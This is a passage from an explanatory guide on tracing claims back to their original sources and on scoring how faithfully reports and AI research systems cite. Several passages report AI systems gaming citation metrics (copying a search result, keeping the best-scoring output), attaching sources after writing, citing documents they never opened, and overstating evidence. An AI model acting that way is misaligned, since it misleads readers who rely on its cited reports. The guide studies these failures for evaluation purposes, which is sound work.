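The same arithmetic can expose errors in a finished summary. "12 of 80 (30%)" cannot be right, although the calculation does not show which number is wrong. Arithmetic also cannot detect numbers that are consistent with each other but come from the wrong table. For example, another table in the trial might show 9 relapses among the 70 patients who completed the treatment. If the model extracts those numbers for the treated group, the code will correctly calculate a fall of 17 percentage points, but the result will cover only patients who completed the treatment, not the whole treated group.

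## Tracing a claim or figure back to its first source

Even when a summary reports a paper's figure faithfully, the paper may have taken that figure from another work and changed it. A checker has to open the other work to find out. Authors often don't open the works they cite, and the misprints in their reference lists give a rough idea of how often this happens.

### What copied misprints reveal

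Suppose an author cites page 1181 of a journal as page 1811. Another author is unlikely to make the same slip independently, so if the wrong number turns up in later articles, their authors probably copied it. Simkin and Roychowdhury used this idea in *Read before you cite!* (2002) to estimate how many people consult the works they cite. Their main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, with about 4,300 citations. Of those, 196 had a misprint in the volume, page or year, but there were only 45 distinct misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times.

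151 of the 196 misprints repeated an earlier one. If everyone who made the other 45 consulted the original, the share who did so is 45/196, or 23%. But someone who copies a reference can also mistype it, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model that allows for this.

In the model, each new author finds the reference in an article that already cites the work. With probability R, the author takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them from that article. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with probability M. After N citations, the expected number of distinct misprints, D, is therefore MN. The total number of misprinted citations, T, also includes the copies. The chance that the next citation contains a misprint is

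M + (1 − R)(1 − M)(T/N)

The second term covers an author who copies, without a new slip, a reference that was already wrong. After many citations, the misprinted share settles at a level where the next citation is as likely to contain a misprint as the earlier ones were. The expression then equals T/N, which gives

T/N = M/(R + M − MR)

Substituting D/N for M and solving for R gives

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

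For the Kosterlitz–Thouless paper, N is 4,300, T is 196 and D is 45, so R is 0.22. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) reports values from 11% to 58% for twelve renowned physics papers. These may be slightly high, because the misprinted share takes a long time to settle. Correcting for this lowers the Kosterlitz–Thouless estimate to 17%, and fitting a single value to all twelve papers gives about 18%.

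Critics objected that copying a reference does not prove that an author skipped the paper, since the author might have read it and then copied the reference from someone else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied in 2002 that, before the internet, copying a reference saved almost no effort for someone who had the paper at hand, and that anyone who used a faulty reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. In 2011 they conceded that they could not rigorously prove their case, but argued that not reading was the simplest explanation and that rival explanations needed data.

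That reply shifts the burden of proof but doesn't measure reading. R is better understood as the share of authors who took the citation details from the original or another trusted source, such as a major database, which is how Simkin and Roychowdhury defined a "reader". R could underestimate or overestimate actual reading, since a careful reader may paste in a colleague's reference and someone who downloads an accurate record may never open the paper.

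The data have smaller problems too. Some authors repeated their own misprints, and allowing for that raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. Simkin and Roychowdhury compared 88 apparent misprints with the articles themselves and found that 16 were database errors. Some misprints are also more likely than others, but about 40% of all misprints would have to be the same one for chance to explain the 78 identical page numbers. The method works only for famous papers, because others don't accumulate enough misprints. Authors are more likely to come across a less famous paper directly, and the estimated share who consulted the original is about 33% for citations to *Physical Review D* papers in general.

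The formula for T/N also shows how much checking helps. If authors make a new misprint 1% of the time and 22% of them consult the original, 4.4% of citations end up with a misprint. With the same rate of new misprints, the figure falls to 2.0% if 50% consult the original and to 1.2% if 80% do. At 80%, most of the remaining errors are new misprints, which consulting the original does not prevent.

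Claims probably change more often than page numbers, because authors reword them. If 5% of restatements distorted a claim and the distortions spread as page-number errors do, 19% of citations would misreport the claim when 22% of authors consulted the original, and 6% would when 80% did. Real distortions may not follow this pattern exactly, since an author who knows the subject can correct a claim without seeing the original.

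### How claims gain support without evidence

Authors do copy distorted wording. Cole and Cole introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage from a book by Ortega. Of seven later papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage, six repeated all three distortions, according to a study by Hoerman and Nowicke that Simkin and Roychowdhury describe.

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the literature. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

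Four papers that supported the claim, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the 214 citations to original data. The other 6% went to six papers whose data weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of those six, researchers had examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them.

Much of the spread happened through review articles. Greenberg uses "amplification" to mean that support for a claim grows through citations to papers that contain no data on it. To measure this, he counted citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to another. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A through B to C. A single review was on 63% of all the paths in the network.

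Authors also stated the claim with more certainty as they repeated it. One paper had suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating, without qualification, that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations for statements about this timing, nine were to papers that contained nothing on the point. Three other papers cited a study as confirming the main claim, though it had found no amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

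Those three citations eventually led to 7,848 supportive paths. One new citation can extend many existing paths, so paths multiply much faster than papers, and the total does not mean that thousands of authors were misled. Greenberg studied how belief in the claim spread and did not run experiments to test whether it was true.

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, applied the same approach to two claims that open many papers about water: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops, and that it accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. They report that, across 3,693 documents, about 80% of citation paths for the first figure and 60% for the second lead to no supporting data. Half of these paths are dead ends, and the other half stop at a document that states the figure without data or a citation. Another 11% of paths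 end at documents they could not obtain.

The 60% and 80% may be too high. The formula in the methods section counts documents with at least one chain to a given kind of endpoint, not individual chains. If a document has one chain to a dead end, another to an unsupported statement and a third to real data, adding the percentages for the first two endpoints counts it twice, even though it also leads to data.

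Documents with data are certainly rare, but the paper is inconsistent about how rare. In the introduction, they make up about 1.5% of all the documents cited for the figures. In the results section, they make up about 1.5% of only the documents at the end of a chain, which would mean three or four for the food figure and about thirteen for the water figure.

Authors often replaced ranges with single figures. One document stated that irrigation accounts for 40% of global food production but cited a source that gave 40–45%. Other authors changed "up to 40%" to 40%. Authors turned an uncertain figure into a plain fact in 9% of the paths and did the opposite in about 8%.

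Some papers also changed what the figures measured. One study credited irrigation with about 40% of food production, citing a paper in which the 40% referred to calories. Others replaced water *withdrawals* with water *consumption*. Much of the water farmers withdraw flows back into rivers or the ground, where others can use it, while consumed water is no longer available. Reporting withdrawals as consumption therefore makes irrigation seem to leave far less water for everyone else than it does.

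Puy and colleagues then recalculated both figures from existing datasets and models, and got ranges of 18–50% for crops and 45–90% for water. Their abstract presents the first range as irrigation's share of crop production, although the calculation covered only wheat and maize. The ranges also include extreme results. For water, 95% of the simulations fell between 70% and 85%, so quoting only "45–90%" makes the result sound vaguer than it was. However, Puy and colleagues argue that the true uncertainty is larger, partly because the models they used all rely on the same map of irrigated land.

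### Measuring what gets lost along a chain

Greenberg's study and the one by Puy and colleagues covered only a few claims because people had to read and classify the documents. In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens used software to compare about 13 million citing sentences with the works they cited. They chose sentences that reported a finding from a single source. A trained model compared each one with the sentences in that source that stated results or conclusions, and scored each pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). The researchers kept only the highest score for each citation, which favors the citing author. Most citations scored around 3.5.

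Scores were higher when authors cited their own work, recent work, open-access papers or papers in their own field, as one would expect if the scores partly reflect how well authors know their sources.

To test whether distortions pass from one citing paper to the next, Chen and colleagues compared about 50,000 pairs of papers from the same year and field. Both papers in a pair cited the same claim from the same original paper, but one also cited an intermediary, another paper that had cited the original. The papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on fidelity to the original. They also tended to score lower when the intermediary had reported the original less faithfully.

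A difference of 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5 is too small to matter for any one sentence. The effect of relying on an intermediary could be larger, because some authors in the comparison group may have taken the claim from an intermediary without citing it. It could also be smaller, because papers that cite several works on a point may describe each one more loosely.

The score also doesn't measure error. It can fall because an author has harmlessly generalised a finding, and a sentence that omits a crucial limit can still score fairly well. By 2017, fewer than one in five publications citing the 1980 letter on opioid use had mentioned important context such as its hospital setting. A checker who wants to know whether a claim has lost such context still has to read the source.

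### Tracing a claim step by step

A checker usually needs only the chain behind one claim, which is far less work than mapping a whole literature.

1. Write out the claim in full, including what the figure measures, the place, the date and any word such as "about" or "up to".
2. Open the cited work, find the passage that makes the claim, and copy it word for word with its page number.
3. Compare the passage with the version that cited it, and note every change.
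4. See what the work offers in support of the claim, and use the table below to decide whether to continue.
5. If the work cites several sources, follow each of them. It usually makes sense to start with the oldest.
6. On reaching data, read how the authors produced the figure and decide whether it supports the claim as written in step 1.
7. Correct the claim and cite the work that supports it. If no work does, remove the claim or state that its origin is unknown.

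| What the work contains | What to do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, with its own data or calculation | Stop and read the method | Source of data found |
| The claim, with a citation | Follow the citation | Secondary source |
| The claim, with neither | Stop following this branch | Unsupported statement |
| Nothing on the claim | Stop following this branch | Dead end |
| Unknown, because the checker cannot get the work | Stop following this branch | Unresolved |
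| A citation to a work already on the chain | Stop following this branch | Circular citation |

The first five rows use the categories that Puy and colleagues sorted their documents into. The last row keeps a checker, or a program, from tracing a claim in a loop. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) lists tracing a claim to its earliest source as an open task for software, and suggests that early experiments simply assume that such loops do not occur.

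If no chain of citations leads to data, the checker can search for older works that contain the figure, because later authors may have stopped citing the original. Setting a time limit for this search helps, since a figure that has circulated for fifty years may have no recoverable origin.

The irrigation figures show how this works. Take an invented sentence that cites real sources:

> Irrigation produces 40% of the world's food (World Water Development Report 2014; Aquastat) and consumes 70% of its fresh water (Aquastat).

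The United Nations report at the end of this citation trail does not contain the 40% figure, although Puy and colleagues found at least six documents that cite the report for it.

Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, does contain data, so the checker stops there and reads how the agency produced it. The average across countries is close to 40%, but it is for grain, not food. The data cover 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and the agency has repeated most of the values unchanged since 1995. The data therefore cannot support a statement about the world's food.

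The earliest source of data that Puy and colleagues identified in the literature on the 40% figure is a book by L'vovich, published in Russian in 1974 and in English in 1979. L'vovich's 40% was a forecast of the share of grain that irrigation would have to supply in 2000. Only one document in the network cites the book, so later authors may well have got their 40% from somewhere else. The earliest known source did not necessarily start the chain of citations, and it is seldom the best evidence for the claim today.

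The second half of the sentence is better supported. Aquastat's figure is for withdrawals by agriculture, so "consumes" is wrong and "irrigation" should be "agriculture". The 70% matches a weighted average across countries, while the plain average and the median are far from it. Puy and colleagues conclude that the data support 70% only as a trend that mainly reflects the largest water users. But if the weights are each country's total withdrawals, the weighted average is exactly agriculture's share of the world's withdrawals. A plain average would count Luxembourg as heavily as India. On this evidence, the 70% figure is much sounder than the 40% one, even if authors have cited it carelessly.

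The checker could then rewrite the sentence:

> Agriculture accounts for about 70% of the fresh water that people withdraw worldwide (Aquastat). Irrigation's share of food production is less certain. For wheat and maize, estimates range from 18% to 50% (Puy and colleagues, 2025).

### Whether language models cite the origin

A model that writes a summary from this literature will encounter repetitions of a claim far more often than its source. In a deep research system, models may also pass notes to one another, adding more steps between the source and the summary. But there is little direct evidence on how often models cite the original source of a claim, and the two most relevant tests have conflicting results.

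In *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) asked early deep research tools from OpenAI and Google to survey language technology research in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya. They found that both tools relied mostly on survey papers and summaries and had trouble identifying where information came from. The test was small, and the authors rated the tools' reports themselves. In *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), by contrast, the deep research tools in ChatGPT and Claude cited only primary research articles across repeated runs.

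A model that cites only research articles may still miss a claim's original source, because an article can be a primary source for its own results and a secondary source for everything in its introduction. Authors usually mentioned the irrigation figures in the first lines of an article to show why their topic mattered, and journal articles and other scientific publications amplified the figures more than policy documents did. Testing whether models cite original sources therefore requires looking up each claim, as a human checker would.

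Models can also misattribute a passage within a single document. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a test on 102 articles in which the tools invented no references, but one quotation that a tool credited to an article came from a referee's comment.

There is better evidence that models favour already popular works. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the real papers that ten models cited had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, while the medians for the fields were 50 to 100. This comparison overstates the models' bias, because human authors also favour well-known papers.

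Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared models and people more fairly by having both fill the same gaps. They removed sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to write replacements and choose works to cite. The models saw the paper's title, the section heading and one sentence on either side of the gap. For citations that supported a point, the models chose works with up to 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' choices. When citing work to disagree with it or improve on it, the models chose papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human authors' choices.

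The models also changed the purpose of many citations. Where the human author had contrasted a work with their own or disagreed with it, the models did the same only 35% to 51% of the time, and 13% to 31% of their replacements supported the cited work instead. They turned support into disagreement in only 4% to 8% of cases. Part of the problem was that the models did not have access to the criticism they were meant to reproduce. But the human authors supported and contrasted works about equally often, so missing context alone would probably have caused similar numbers of errors in both directions. Giving GPT-5.1 web search made almost no difference. If models write this way in practice, they could worsen the pattern Greenberg found, in which hardly anyone cited critical papers.

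Models tend to choose the same papers even when they can't see which ones are cited most. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* tested eleven models on picking references from random sets of thirty real papers, each set covering one topic, with the citation counts hidden and the authors' names replaced. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the model had chosen at random, and models from different companies largely favoured the same papers. Eight experts who worked through some of the same sets showed no such pattern, although one of them did most of the work. If several models cite the same paper for a claim, that is therefore weak evidence that it is the best source, let alone the original one.

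Researchers have also tested how well models find a source when that is their only task. *CiteME* (2024) gives a model excerpts that each refer unambiguously to one other paper, which it has to identify. Onweller and colleagues report that early models succeeded 4% to 18% of the time, and that a later system with search reached 68%. In a similar test in *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the best model found the cited paper 72% of the time. Only the cited paper counted as correct, so if the author cited a review for someone else's finding, a model that found the original study would be marked wrong.

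Tracing a claim also means following references from one paper to the next. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) describes a program in which a model examines each link in a citation chain before judging the final citation. In *AgentHop*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of this skill. They gave 19 models a starting paper and 1,011 multiple-choice questions whose answers lay one or two citations away, sometimes in two different papers. The models could search, list a paper's references and read sections within a limited budget.

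The models had difficulty judging when to stop reading. OpenAI's models tended to answer too early, which accounted for 34% to 44% of the cases in which they failed to read both papers on questions that needed two. DeepSeek's models, Kimi-K2.5 and others often kept reading after they had found the paper they needed. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 89.1%, but it read all the necessary papers for only about 82% of the questions. It gave about one in eight of its correct answers without reading everything needed, perhaps by using prior knowledge or eliminating the other options. Because a correct answer does not show that the model followed the chain of sources, anyone who asks a model to trace a claim should also ask for the passage it found at each step.

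## Scoring a report or a system

Researchers combine verdicts on many claim-source pairs into a score to judge how reliable a whole report is or which of two systems cites more faithfully. The score is usually citation recall, citation precision or both.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the two measures to grade search engines that answer in prose:

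citation recall = statements that their cited sources fully support / statements that need a citation

citation precision = citations that contribute support / all citations

Leaving claims uncited lowers recall. Citing every available source for every sentence would keep recall high but greatly reduce precision, because most of the citations would not support the sentences they are attached to.

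*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turns these definitions into rules that a program can apply, as part of a test called ALCE. Suppose a statement s cites a set of passages C. Let φ(X, s) be 1 if the passages in X, read together, entail s, and 0 if they don't. An entailment model computes φ.

- The statement counts towards recall if φ(C, s) = 1.
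- A citation c counts towards precision if φ(C, s) = 1 and, in addition, either c supports s by itself or the remaining passages fail to support s once c is gone.

The table applies these rules to an invented report on green roofs.

| Statement | Cited sources | Counts towards recall? | Citations that count towards precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green roofs keep buildings cooler in summer. | A measured this. B is a guide to roofing law. | Yes | A |
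| They hold back rainwater and attract bees. | C covers only the rainwater and D only the bees. | Yes | C, D |
| They last forty years and never need watering. | E covers only the forty years. | No | None |
| Most cities subsidise them. | None | No | None |
| Total | 5 citations | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

B fails because it doesn't support the statement and the statement doesn't need it. C and D pass because the statement needs both. E is half right but gets no credit because the statement as a whole lacks support.

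The precision rule can reject every citation for a statement that the cited sources together support. Suppose a statement cites three sources, and any two of them would establish it but no single one would. The program rejects all three, because whichever one is removed, the other two still support the statement. Liu, Zhang and Liang relied on human raters who could recognise partial support, and their rule would accept all three.

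When Gao and colleagues compared the program with human raters, the two agreed 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. They also showed that a system could get almost perfect scores on both by copying out the top search result and citing it, which is why ALCE also scores fluency and correctness. In a milder way to exploit the scores, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the program kept the one with the highest recall. On one set of questions, this raised recall by 8.6 percentage points as scored by the program, but by only 4.6 as judged by people.

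### How the rules change the score

Different tests use the same names, such as precision, for different rules. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, accepts a citation if it supports some of the statement's key points. Source E would then pass, and the green-roof report's precision would be 80% instead of 60%. Onweller and colleagues compare each source separately with the whole sentence. Under that rule, C and D would fail because neither covers both rainwater and bees. Only A would pass, so the same five citations would score 20%.

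A system's citation score can depend heavily on the scoring rules. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) applies two sets of rules to the same answers from GPT-3.5. Precision is 39.5% under ALCE's rules and 72.3% under the paper's own, while recall barely changes.

Scores also depend on how far from a claim the program searches for its citation. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of clinical answers, reports the share of claims with a citation for several search windows. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share rises from 47.7% with the narrowest window to 86.3% with the widest. For GPT-5 mini, it is 100% with every window. The choice of window therefore matters most for models that cite sparingly, and it can change which of two models appears to cite more thoroughly.

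### What recall and precision leave out

Despite its name, citation recall does not measure whether a system found the relevant research. A report could miss the largest study on its topic and still score 100% on both measures. Testing for missing sources requires a separate list of works the report should have found, such as the references in a good recent review.

The scores also don't measure one-sided selection. If six trials found that a drug worked and six found that it didn't, a report could cite only the first six and describe each perfectly. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, mention an earlier audit, DeepTRACE, which found that deep research systems gave one-sided answers to debated questions.

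A report can also use its sources selectively. Singha Roy and colleagues use "smoothing" for a conclusion that part of the cited evidence supports, but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. In one example, a report concluded that one image-generation method looked more promising than the method behind Stable Diffusion. One of the cited papers found that people preferred the first method's images, but that method scored lower on an automatic test in a table in the same paper. A judge model that is given only the favourable passage would accept the citation.

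A page can also support a claim but still be a poor source for it. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore rates the sources' credibility separately from whether they support the answer.

Finally, the scores don't measure whether a source influenced the answer. A model may write from memory and attach sources afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT answer without any documents, then using search software to attach the closest passage to each statement. The answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, almost as many as when ChatGPT read passages first (40.4%), but citation recall was much lower (26.7% compared with 73.6%).

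In that experiment, the citations added after the answer was written scored poorly because many of the attached passages didn't match it. Better search software would find more passages that agree with the answer, raising the score even though the answer still wasn't based on the sources. This is dangerous because a search for agreement is unlikely to find evidence against the answer.

Current systems don't necessarily read what they cite either. Singha Roy and colleagues examined logs from two agents that each wrote 65 reports. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, or about 100 words.

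### Evaluations from 2023 to May 2026

Liu, Zhang and Liang tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in early 2023, with 1,450 questions for each. On average, citation recall was 51.5% and precision was 74.5%. The systems have since changed or disappeared. Precision had a correlation of −0.96 with how useful people found the answers, though that figure presumably compares the four systems' averages and so rests on only four points. Their explanation is that some systems copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but filled the answers with text that didn't address the question.

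Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions, using a program called SourceCheckup to check 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

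Those two figures for GPT-4o imply that unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. If they had been spread at random, only about 3% of answers with ten statements would have been fully supported, but more than half of the answers were. Assuming that the answers were similar in length, roughly 60% of the statements in the faulty ones must have lacked support. An average over statements hides this pattern, which matters to someone who reads only one answer.

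In the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), SourceCheckup's rule for support was lenient in that a statement passed if any source in the same answer supported it, even one attached to a different sentence. The judge model, GPT-4, agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. *Generating Medical Errors*, Stanford HAI's account of the preprint, gives almost the same failure rates for GPT-4 with retrieval as the published paper gives for GPT-4o with web search.

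*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested long reports instead of short answers, using 100 tasks written by specialists in 22 fields. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted each statement that had a web link and judged whether the linked page supported it. The table shows the four deep research systems and the best-known of the twelve ordinary models with search. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

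| System | Citations supported | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32 | 2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 41 | 12 |

Gemini and Grok had similar percentages, but Gemini's reports contained many more citations, both unsupported and sound. These percentages are a form of precision and exclude statements without links, so a system could have improved its score by leaving doubtful claims uncited.

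The next table gives separate results for the fourteen models that Onweller and colleagues tested in 2026.

| Model | Tasks that yielded a cited report | Citations on topic | Citations supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
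| Codex | 100.0% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The paper describes a set of 130 queries, but each model was probably tested on fewer. No whole number of queries out of 130 rounds to 83.3%, 93.3%, 96.7% or 16.7%, but all four percentages are possible with 30. If each model was tested on 30 queries, the figures for Pixtral Large come from five reports.

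The rankings within each table are more informative than any comparison between the two. The tables don't establish that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026, because the tests differed. Onweller and colleagues took some of their queries from *DeepResearch Bench* but added others from BrowseComp, a set of hard fact-finding questions. They also assigned citations to sentences differently and used a different judge.

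### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also capped the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. When they raised the cap from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell.

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 35.5% | 37.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 69.2% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

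The average drop, given as 42% in the abstract, is 42 percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6). The paper's explanation is information overload, meaning that a model that has gathered more text is more likely to mix up its sources. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

One possible explanation for the decline is chance, especially at shallow depths. The tables give percentages without counts, but the smallest sample that yields GPT-5.4's first figure, 78.6%, is 11 out of 14. If that figure does come from 14 pairs, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 92%. Opus 4.6's 80.0% could be as few as 4 out of 5, and its 57.9% could be 11 out of 19. With samples that small, chance alone could easily produce the whole decline for Opus 4.6. The actual samples may be multiples of these sizes, which would make chance a less likely explanation.

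GPT-5.4's decline is harder to dismiss, because the percentages at 150 calls imply at least 120 pairs. But most of the decline happens in the first and last steps, and support fell by only 9 points between 10 and 100 calls. The final drop, from 37.2% to 16.7%, could come from one or two bad reports with many citations, since pairs from the same report tend to fail together.

The judge may also have seen too little of each source. When checking whether a citation was on topic, the program cut the source to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. The paper does not specify the limit for checking support. If it was the same, the judge would have marked a claim as unsupported whenever the evidence came after the cutoff. A longer search may well lead a model to longer documents and to details deep in them, so the measured support would fall even if the model reported every detail correctly.

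The way the program assigned citations could have the same effect. It paired uncited sentences with a later citation, though these sentences may have been the model's own commentary, and each source had to support the whole sentence alone. If more searching leads a model to write longer passages and combine more sources in one sentence, both rules will produce more failures.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by judging the same reports again with the full text of every source, with all of a sentence's sources read together, and with only the sentence next to each citation. If support still fell as the number of searches increased, overload would be a much more convincing explanation. For now, the result is a good reason to check reports from long searches carefully, but it is too weak a reason to limit a system to two searches, which would make it miss more of the relevant research.

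### Results for late-2026 models

In their October 2026 study of smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems: GPT Luna 5.6, GPT Sol 5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 with web search, Gemini Deep Research, and the open systems DR Tulu and QUEST. Their program extracts a report's main conclusions, then searches every document the report cites, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. After grouping the evidence by topic, a judge model scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (misleading), and a score of 3 or more counts as material smoothing.

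On the largest set of questions, the share of conclusions with material smoothing was 27% for Sol, 29% for Luna, 52% for Opus 5.5 and 60% for Sonnet 5. It was 55% and 61% for the open systems, and 93% for Gemini. These rates are probably too high, because when a person rescored 73 conclusions, they gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of those the judge had scored that high. But two people gave identical scores only 58% of the time, so the judge was not much less consistent than they were.

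Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, mainly because Gemini did a lot of both. But within each system, the number of documents cited had almost no relation to smoothing, which suggests that citing more documents doesn't itself cause smoothing.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited, turned off web search, and told them to match the strength of their conclusions to the evidence. Material smoothing fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions had nearly as much effect alone. The models had far more text to work with than before, and they represented it better. Smoothing is different from a failed citation, so this does not refute the result for GPT-5.4, but it suggests that not reading sources may be a bigger problem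 than having many of them.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates nine systems: ChatGPT Deep Research (running GPT-6), Gemini, Claude, LongCat, Kimi, DuMate, Qwen, GPT Researcher and MiniMax. Each wrote 40 reports. The judge, GPT-5.5, scores reports individually on some criteria and compares them in pairs on others. It looks up only the claims that could affect its decision. It matched people's preferences for 69 of 80 pairs of reports.

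*CompareDR* mainly measures overall quality. Evidence contributes 30% of the total score, so a system whose evidence score is 10 points lower loses only 3 points overall, and better prose can make up the difference. A buyer who cares about citations should therefore look at the evidence score and ignore the total. On 119 pairs in which one report was a deliberately altered version of the other, the study's combined method recognised the change in quality with a macro F1 of 64.2%, compared with 37.8% for scoring each report separately.

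### Auditing one long report

A published score measures a system's average performance on somebody else's questions. A reader who has to rely on a particular report can audit it directly.

1. Number every claim-source pair. List separately any statements that need a citation but have none.
2. Check every pair behind the main conclusions, and use a random number generator to draw a sample of the rest. Choosing by eye favours claims that look odd.
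3. Before reading any sources, decide how to count partial support and how much weight to give minor errors.
4. Have two people judge each pair without seeing each other's verdicts. Record how often they agreed, then settle the disagreements.
5. Publish the counts and a confidence interval as well as the final percentage.

Suppose that a report has 300 pairs, and that 9 of a random 60 fail. The failure rate is 15%, but another sample would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas for small samples and low rates, is

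[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 8% to 26%, or from about 24 to 78 faulty pairs in the whole report. (Because the sample covers a fifth of the report, the exact interval is about a tenth narrower.) The pooled error rate for human-written medical papers, 17%, is well inside this range, so the audit could not show that the report was better or worse than they are.

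Checking more pairs narrows the interval, but slowly. With 30 failures in 200 pairs, it would still run from 11% to 21%. Even finding no failures in 60 pairs is compatible with an error rate of up to 6%.

If the auditors check some pairs in full and sample the others, they need to weight each group's failure rate by the group's size. Suppose 20 of the 300 pairs support the main conclusions, and the auditors check all 20 and find 2 failures. They then check a random 40 of the other 280 and find 6. The estimated total is 2 + 280 × 6/40 = 44 failures, or about 15% of the pairs. Pooling the 60 checked pairs gives 8 failures, or 13%, which is lower because the important pairs fail less often and are overrepresented.

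Sources that the auditors can't obtain add to the uncertainty. If they can't obtain the source for 6 of the original 60 pairs, and 9 of the other 54 fail, the failure rate among the checked pairs is 17%. The rate for the full sample is between 15% (if all 6 are sound) and 25% (if none is).

Severity weights make the score reflect how much damage the errors do. If 4 of the 9 failures are major and count as 1, and 5 are minor and count as a half, the weighted rate is 6.5/60, or 11%. Counting minor errors as a fifth would give 8%. Neither weight is inherently correct, so the auditors should choose one in advance and also publish the unweighted counts. The Wilson formula does not apply to weighted scores, but the auditors can estimate the uncertainty by drawing 60 pairs from the sample many times, with replacement, and measuring how much the score varies.

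Comparing two systems requires many reports from each, because pairs from one report share a topic, a set of sources and often the same mistakes. The effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of pairs from each report and r is the correlation between them. If r is 0.1, 200 pairs taken ten at a time from twenty reports carry as much information as 105 independent ones. Taken from just two reports, they are worth only 18. Hirsch and colleagues, who were comparing the components of research systems, used a design of the first kind, with up to ten sentences per component on each of twenty tasks.

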